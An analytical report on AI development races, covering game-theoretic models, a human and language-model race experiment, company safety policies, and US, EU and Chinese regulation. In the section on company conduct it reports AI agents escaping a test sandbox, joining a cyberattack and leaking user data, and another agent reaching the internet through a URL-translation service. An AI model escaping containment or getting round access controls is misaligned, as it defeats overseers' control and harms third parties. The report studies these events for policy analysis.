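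Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race can continue however large the loss from a catastrophe would be, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a great enough danger stops it. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize. Let X be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, q the probability that the system is safe and D the loss to each player if it is not. The player that deploys first expects qX − (1 − q)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − q)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player therefore prefers to go first whenever qX is greater than I.

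Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and the system is safe with a probability of 80 per cent. If each player would lose 400 in a catastrophe, the first to deploy expects to lose 10, while a player that lets its rival go first expects to lose 80. If each would lose 4,000, the expected losses are 730 and 800. Going first is better by 70 in both cases. Tan calls the range in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger and does not discourage players from deploying. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

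The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether restraint by one player makes anyone safer. In Tan's comparison it does not, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system and the chance of catastrophe stays at 20 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that pauses lowers the hazard at least until its rival catches up, and for longer if the rival also slows down. Tan draws a similar contrast with a nuclear standoff, where holding fire can preserve the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter a first strike.

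Suppose instead that holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, perhaps because the rival sometimes holds back too. If a catastrophe means a loss of 400, holding back reduces the expected loss by 20, which is less than the 70 gained by going first. If the loss is 4,000, the reduction is 200, so the player waits.

Tan justifies the assumption by considering a race that is already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. This is plausible for the last days of a close race, when each side is sure the other is about to deploy, but less so for a race that lasts years, in which competitors can observe and influence one another. The assumption also fits better when many firms compete, because one firm among twenty can do little about the total danger. This helps explain the critical number of firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and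 colleagues.

Believing that it is more careful than its rival can give a player another reason to race. If it thinks its own system is 80 per cent safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, going first also appears to reduce the chance of catastrophe. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason becomes. Two competitors can each believe that their own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

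### When the game is not a prisoner's dilemma

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* challenges the assumption, common among critics of a pause in AI development, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that a catastrophe could harm a country more than coming second would.

Each of two countries in its model either races or pauses. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses avoids this danger but becomes less likely to win. C is the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give these results:

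| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the problem is trust, because each country would pause if it knew its rival would. The boundaries are lower when winning matters less, falling to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 rather than 1.

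This is a sound objection to the claim that self-interest always forces countries to race. It does not show that a pause is likely, because a race is just as stable as a pause in the second row, and governments act on how much harm they believe a catastrophe would do. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. The paper acknowledges that politicians facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

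When countries are unequal, the leader can choose to pause while the laggard races. Under the formulas, this happens if the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The laggard's chance of winning then rises from 12 to 38 per cent, but the leader still pauses because the added danger from racing would outweigh its better chance of winning.

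*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a lagging state would deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In their model, a laggard does this only if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile, it waits until it has caught up. Helping a laggard catch up can therefore make a moderately hostile state willing to use the technology for the first time, but it can also mean that a very hostile state no longer needs to take the risk of deploying early. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is the most dangerous kind when the teams know each other's capabilities, but in this model that is not always true.

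Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety improvements can backfire. If rivals are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer may persuade the rivals to use them, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the total danger. Gan finds a milder version of the same effect. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across Gan's calculations of this effect, the speed-up cancels between about a quarter and a third of the gain.

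## Evidence from experiments and from AI companies

Models of technological races assume that competitors identify and make their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by paying volunteers to race each other online. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company against one rival, and in every round both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development.

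### A race for £2

A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. An Unsafe choice also earned more in each round, 2.4 units rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize equally.

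The winner could still suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same danger, but a loser faced none. In a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected earnings:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
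|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player always chooses Safe, the rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, a pair that always chooses Unsafe does far worse than a pair that always chooses Safe. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize.

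From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would choose it less often at 90. The lack of difference may be partly because the higher maximum reduces the value of a single Unsafe choice by only 4 units, as the last row of the table shows. The rate was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Participants' choices among six gambles, a separate measure of their attitudes to risk, did not predict their behaviour in the race, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

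The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory. In the clearest one, participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. (The odds are the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe.) In a second analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

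The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so laggards took more risks than leaders. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. In the same estimates, if both had just chosen Unsafe, each step of lead raised the odds by about a fifth. In an analysis that ignores these distinctions, leaders were, if anything, slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe. Because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from its cause.

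Every participant competed against a rival for a prize, so the experiment cannot show how much risk the same people would have taken without a race. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas harm to others is central to Manheim's claim. People might be more careful if their choices endangered a stranger, or less careful if the stranger bore all of the loss.

### Language models in the same game

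In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play two-player races under the same rules, and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants. The people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

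Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues compared the human and machine races with eleven typical patterns of play. People played in all eleven ways, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fitted only three. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, yet more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

As with people, the effect of position in the race was unstable. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as someone who likes large gambles, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

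Pham and colleagues warn against treating such choices as strategy. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, on its understanding of the game. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when working out how a round would change the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected earnings. The larger models may understand the game much better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that a model has weighed the risk.

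The two studies are more useful for checking theory than for forecasting what companies will do. Pham and colleagues also report predictions from a simple evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. In its main version, players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60, and only 2 per cent when it is 90. Real people's choices changed far less with the level of risk. The language models all faced the same rewards, yet their rates of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. The payoffs of a race therefore do not by themselves determine how its players will behave, and the character of whoever makes the decision may matter a great deal.

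Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. They have customers, insurers and regulators, and they can negotiate with rivals or wait for more information. But they also have investors who expect a return, and managers in a race that lasts years have time to persuade themselves that a risk is acceptable. We therefore need evidence about real companies to tell whether rivalry makes them less careful.

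### The money at stake

The rewards for speed in AI are very large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, about $1.4 trillion a year. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars each. Mills argues that they must keep offering better models to justify those valuations, and outpace their competitors to earn a profit on the investment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would also hurt many people outside AI companies.

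These sums give the companies a motive to hurry, but they don't show that any company has cut back on safety. They also give the companies more to lose, so by Shavell's reasoning a company worth trillions has more reason to prevent an accident than a start-up with no assets. That protection is weaker than it looks, because most of the company's value rests on hopes of future profits, and a serious accident could wipe out that value before any court awarded damages.

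Spending on safety is much harder to measure. OpenAI runs automated systems that watch its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. A company in a hurry would be tempted to avoid that expense. But the figure covers neither safety research nor the much larger cost of building data centres, so it doesn't show what share of its resources OpenAI devotes to safety.

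### Safety cuts and their causes

Several leading AI companies have published policies that describe when a model becomes dangerous and what the company will do about it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features these policies share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company has safeguards ready. If companies kept these commitments whatever their rivals did, a race could not weaken the safeguards that the commitments cover.

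At least one policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The reasoning resembles Tan's argument that one player's restraint achieves little if another creates the danger anyway.

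This is unusually direct evidence of a link between rivalry and safeguards, because OpenAI put the link in writing in advance. But being allowed to lower a standard doesn't mean OpenAI has done so, and the conditions would stop it from simply matching its most careless competitor. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

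Evidence that a company actually cut safety work is harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the time it gave people to test new models from months to days, while under pressure to release them quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. If the new tests found as many problems as the old ones, the shorter schedule was not a safety cut. If they found fewer, it would still be unclear whether OpenAI would have kept the longer schedule without a close rival.

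In a more serious failure in July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every test and training run in which models could use tools. It had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous, namely its own staff's work with the strongest models and the largest training runs.

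The gap in monitoring coincided with the race, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation shows that the race caused the gap. A company with no rivals could also have misjudged where the danger lay, or saved money on monitoring because outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the loss from an escape. Manheim's first premise could therefore explain the gap without the second.

OpenAI's formal procedures also focused more on later stages. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally. The July agents escaped at an earlier stage, during tests of their hacking skills. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and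 error from rewards. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

The people who make these decisions also offer evidence. In a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies blame "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company from slowing down alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that staff at the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by AI companies and for government measures that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

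Insiders' testimony is good evidence that rivalry discourages companies from slowing down, because insiders are well placed to know what pressure they feel and many have money at stake in the companies they want to slow down. It is weaker evidence about any particular safeguard, because few of these statements identify a skipped test or a dropped precaution. Companies also benefit from blaming competition, since it shifts responsibility for their own choices onto others.

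### Companies that slowed down alone

OpenAI's conduct after the July escape is the best counterevidence. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, could not resume until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case from the same summer, in which the company suspended its staff's access to a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

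The new controls soon proved inadequate. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, this time until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

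OpenAI slowed down without a common rule or a promise from anyone else to follow, which a company in the simple prisoner's dilemma would never do. Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Axios noted that both companies were delaying some releases but neither was stopping.

The pauses challenge Manheim less than they first appear to. Both came after an escape, when OpenAI had systems to repair and a reputation to protect, so they show a company responding to a visible failure rather than making a sacrifice to prevent an unseen one. Together they lasted less than a month, and in Gan's model a full month's delay reduces a racing company's expected payoff by less than 3 per cent. The longer delay to the largest run was probably a greater sacrifice, but a company that accepted all these delays might still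 refuse to wait a year.

Companies have also held back finished models. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some models to selected partners before offering them more widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

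A company that holds back a model loses sales but gives software makers time to fix the flaws. This does not necessarily slow the race, because the company can still use the model in its own research. A rule about releases would do little to limit that use. Axios reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

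A company that planned to cut safety work quietly would have little reason to invite outside evaluators. Their reports could also make careful work visible to customers and investors. However, Mills reports doubts about the evaluators' independence, because some have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders. Evaluators who expose a cut may also have no power to reverse it.

The most hopeful argument is that a race could reward safety because safety wins customers. Mills mentions two pressures of this kind. Some customers regard open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, as safer than the leading companies' models. A company that sells an unsafe product may also face civil or even criminal liability.

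The argument is strongest for harms that customers notice. For instance, OpenAI's escaped agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, which gave users who learned of it a reason to switch to another company. Hugging Face could not protect itself by switching, because it had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. People who relied on the US and Australian government websites that other OpenAI agents disrupted could not protect themselves this way either. Competition for customers may therefore make products safer while leaving systemic safety underfunded.

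### What 272 experts expected

Because few decisions can be traced to a single cause, expert judgement is another source of evidence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their own expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

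"Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures, compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

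The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7 per cent. For dangerous capabilities, they expected a fall of about the same number of percentage points, to 12 per cent. They therefore judged competition to be proportionally more manageable. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so experts may have imagined different policies, including some that would be very hard to agree on.

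The study defined competitive dynamics as an AI "race" in which rapid development increases the risk that companies release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition assumes that rivalry causes companies to neglect safety, so the study cannot settle whether it does. The experts judged how much harm such a race would do. Many of them are also co-authors of the study, as are Manheim and Han, so it is not a wholly independent check on the fragile world hypothesis or the race experiments.

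The study also treated any outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people alive today, far below the one in ten that Arnscheidt and colleagues use as their reference point.

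## Growth policy and rivalry among states and regions

Many of the models of AI races suggest a common rule as the remedy, and governments are the obvious bodies to make one. But governments compete too, and Manheim's claim covers states and regions as well as companies. A government that wants growth may hesitate to restrict its own companies if foreign ones remain unrestricted.

### Two predictions about standards

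Regulatory competition is rivalry among governments to attract business through the rules they set. One prediction is that it lowers standards. If two regions want the same factory, each can offer weaker pollution rules, and both may end up with weak rules even though the factory would have come to one of them anyway. Another prediction is that it raises standards, because a company selling in a large, strict market may find it cheapest to follow that market's rules everywhere.

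Competition between governments can also produce sensible rules. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled communities whose residents earn higher wages if investment arrives but also breathe the pollution it brings. If pollution stays where it is produced, and the model's other ideal conditions hold, each community chooses the right pollution standard because the same people enjoy the gains and suffer the harm.

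Systemic safety often does not meet that condition. Suppose a safety rule for a payment network would prevent expected losses of 100 a year but drive away investment worth 40. If 80 of those losses would fall on foreigners, a government that counts only the 20 at home would reject the rule. The first premise therefore applies to countries as well as companies.

### Pollution rules and product rules

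The prediction that competition lowers standards assumes that strict rules drive business away, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. In the United States, counties that miss federal air quality standards face tighter controls on polluters. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. Some of that activity probably moved to places with looser controls, which would make the national loss smaller, but governors who want jobs care about such moves.

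Competition for investment doesn't necessarily lead governors to weaken their rules. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that American states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws to match the states they competed with for investment. But they tightened enforcement when their competitors did, as well as relaxing it, whereas a race to the bottom predicts only relaxing.

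The evidence of neglect is clearer where the harm crosses a border. In *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, Sigman (2005) studied rivers in states that had taken over administering federal water pollution rules. Water quality downstream of those states was about 4 per cent worse, which Sigman attributed to free riding. The effect is small, but it fits Oates and Schwab's condition.

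Product rules have more often become stricter. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level while letting the state go further. Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adopt EU rules without any foreign government requiring it. Bradford thinks this happens only if the EU market is too valuable to leave, regulators are able and willing to set strict rules, the regulated activity cannot easily move abroad, and making separate versions for other markets costs too much.

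Rules about products are more likely to spread than rules about a company's internal operations, because a company cannot escape product rules by moving its factory. California's exhaust limits, for example, apply to every car sold there, wherever it is made, whereas a steelworks can avoid a limit on its own smoke by moving.

### What this means for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in this way, especially through large American technology companies. Training a separate advanced model for Europe would be very expensive, but a company can release a model only outside Europe, as Meta decided to do in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text.

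A market with strict rules can influence the models released there, as it can the cars sold there, but it has less influence over training and testing in other countries, just as it has less over smoke from their factories. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests in July 2026, so strict European market rules would have had less influence at that stage than the government of the country where the tests took place.

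### The American plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It declared that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. The plan has three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and the electricity to run them, and exports of American AI to allies.

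Several measures directly affect regulatory competition. The White House told federal agencies to find rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them. It also told agencies that award discretionary funds for AI to consider each state's regulations, and to limit funding where those regulations might make it less effective. California and other states with strict rules could then lose federal funding, in addition to any business that moved away.

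The plan also calls for safety work: research on how models reach their answers and how people can control them, government tests of advanced models for threats to national security, and better responses to AI incidents. These measures would add knowledge and emergency capacity, but they would not limit how fast companies may develop AI. As in Gan's model, companies could then cancel part of the safety gain by speeding up.

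### Europe's postponement

The EU started with stricter rules and then delayed some of them. Its AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help employers choose staff, help lenders judge borrowers, or act as safety components in the supply of electricity and water. Providers must manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) dates the change to July 2026.

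Competitiveness was a stated reason for the Omnibus. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that Europe had fallen behind in technology and that its regulation was holding companies back. In July 2025, more than forty heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus that November as part of a wider package on digital rules, and estimated that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

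The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, so companies would have had to follow rules whose details did not yet exist. A government with no foreign rivals might have allowed more time for that reason alone. The delay is therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom, though it is good evidence that worries about growth influence the timing of safety rules. The duties that Europe postponed include some for power and water systems, where a failure can harm many people who never chose the product.

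The EU kept its power over the companies building the most capable models after the Omnibus. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and could lose far more if it were shut out of the European market.

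Europe thus relaxed one set of rules within days of starting to enforce another. The prediction that rules will loosen fits the high-risk duties, which burden many European businesses that use or sell AI, but it fits the general-purpose rules badly. This may be because most of the companies building the largest models are foreign, so strict rules threaten fewer European jobs, but the Commission also had strong safety reasons to supervise those models.

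### What both governments said before the summit

Neither Washington nor Brussels can alone set a common rule for the leading AI companies, because some of them are Chinese. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. By July, officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

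On 12 September, shortly before the visit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a letter urging the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. That weekend, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for AI companies to slow down.

Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In the same post, he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also told an audience, over Nvidia head Jensen Huang's speakerphone, that Amodei's words would not stop American progress.

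China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not explicitly say that China would refuse to slow down. But Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead would threaten American security and that the United States should not sell China advanced chips, so Beijing had reason to suspect that the proposed limit was meant to preserve the American lead.

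Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong shared that suspicion, telling Forlini that the letter was an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead". Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators similarly suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side's offer of restraint can look like a tactic to the other, which makes a common rule hard to negotiate even if both sides would be safer under it.

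### What they agreed in September

Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. At the start of the summit, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which range from a mutual tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods to the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. In the seventh item, the governments decided to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

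The American text is nearly the same as the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both versions. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list still calls the technology AI.

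If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

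Neither text limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The channel also does not supply the information that such a limit would require. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last because each competitor can see whether the other has started racing. A country that hears of an accident elsewhere learns that something went wrong, but not how far ahead the other country has moved.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang saw the working-level talks as an attempt to make stability depend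 less on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi.

### The follow-up in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. About a week earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Washington hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange methods of testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). This suggests the channel from September was not yet working.

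In Shenzhen, Xi again called for coordination on safety and for human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

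Bessent described one firmer result, which was that the leaders had agreed a human must always take part in launching a major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that competition would not affect this promise. That is plausible, since neither country has to give up a more capable model to keep the promise. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have so far found it easier to agree on how to use AI and what to do after an accident than on how fast to develop it.

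### Is China running the same race?

Chinese policy looks less like a sprint to a single goal than American speeches suggest. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, health care and public services. Its best-known targets are adoption rates for new AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans gets most of the benefit whether or not an American hospital did so first.

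China's foreign policy on AI also fits a strategy of getting AI widely used. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, in July 2026. Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download. A country that expected a single winner would have less reason to give its models away, although a company that is behind may do so to reduce a leader's sales.

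However, some evidence suggests that China also wants a higher international rank. In a 2017 national plan, the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which requires overtaking other countries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's aim. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare chance "to reshape the technological balance of power". A government can want both growth at home and a higher rank abroad, and the same data centres serve both purposes.

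If China mostly wants the technology to be widely used, the usual American argument for haste is weaker, because the United States could spend longer on safety without giving anyone a decisive victory. But American officials cannot be sure of China's aims, and Chinese officials hear American leaders promise dominance, so suspicion alone could push each country to speed up.

### Where being first matters

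Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues from history that a country gains economic power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, mainly by spreading it widely rather than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new chemical products, but the United States rose further because it spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. If Ding is right, training nurses and factory engineers to use AI may matter more than owning the best model for a few months.

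Speed brings particular advantages in narrower fields. The first country to find a flaw in widely used software can exploit it, or repair its own systems, before others know about it. Bessent made a similar argument when he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A company that sets a technical standard early can also keep customers who would find it expensive to switch.

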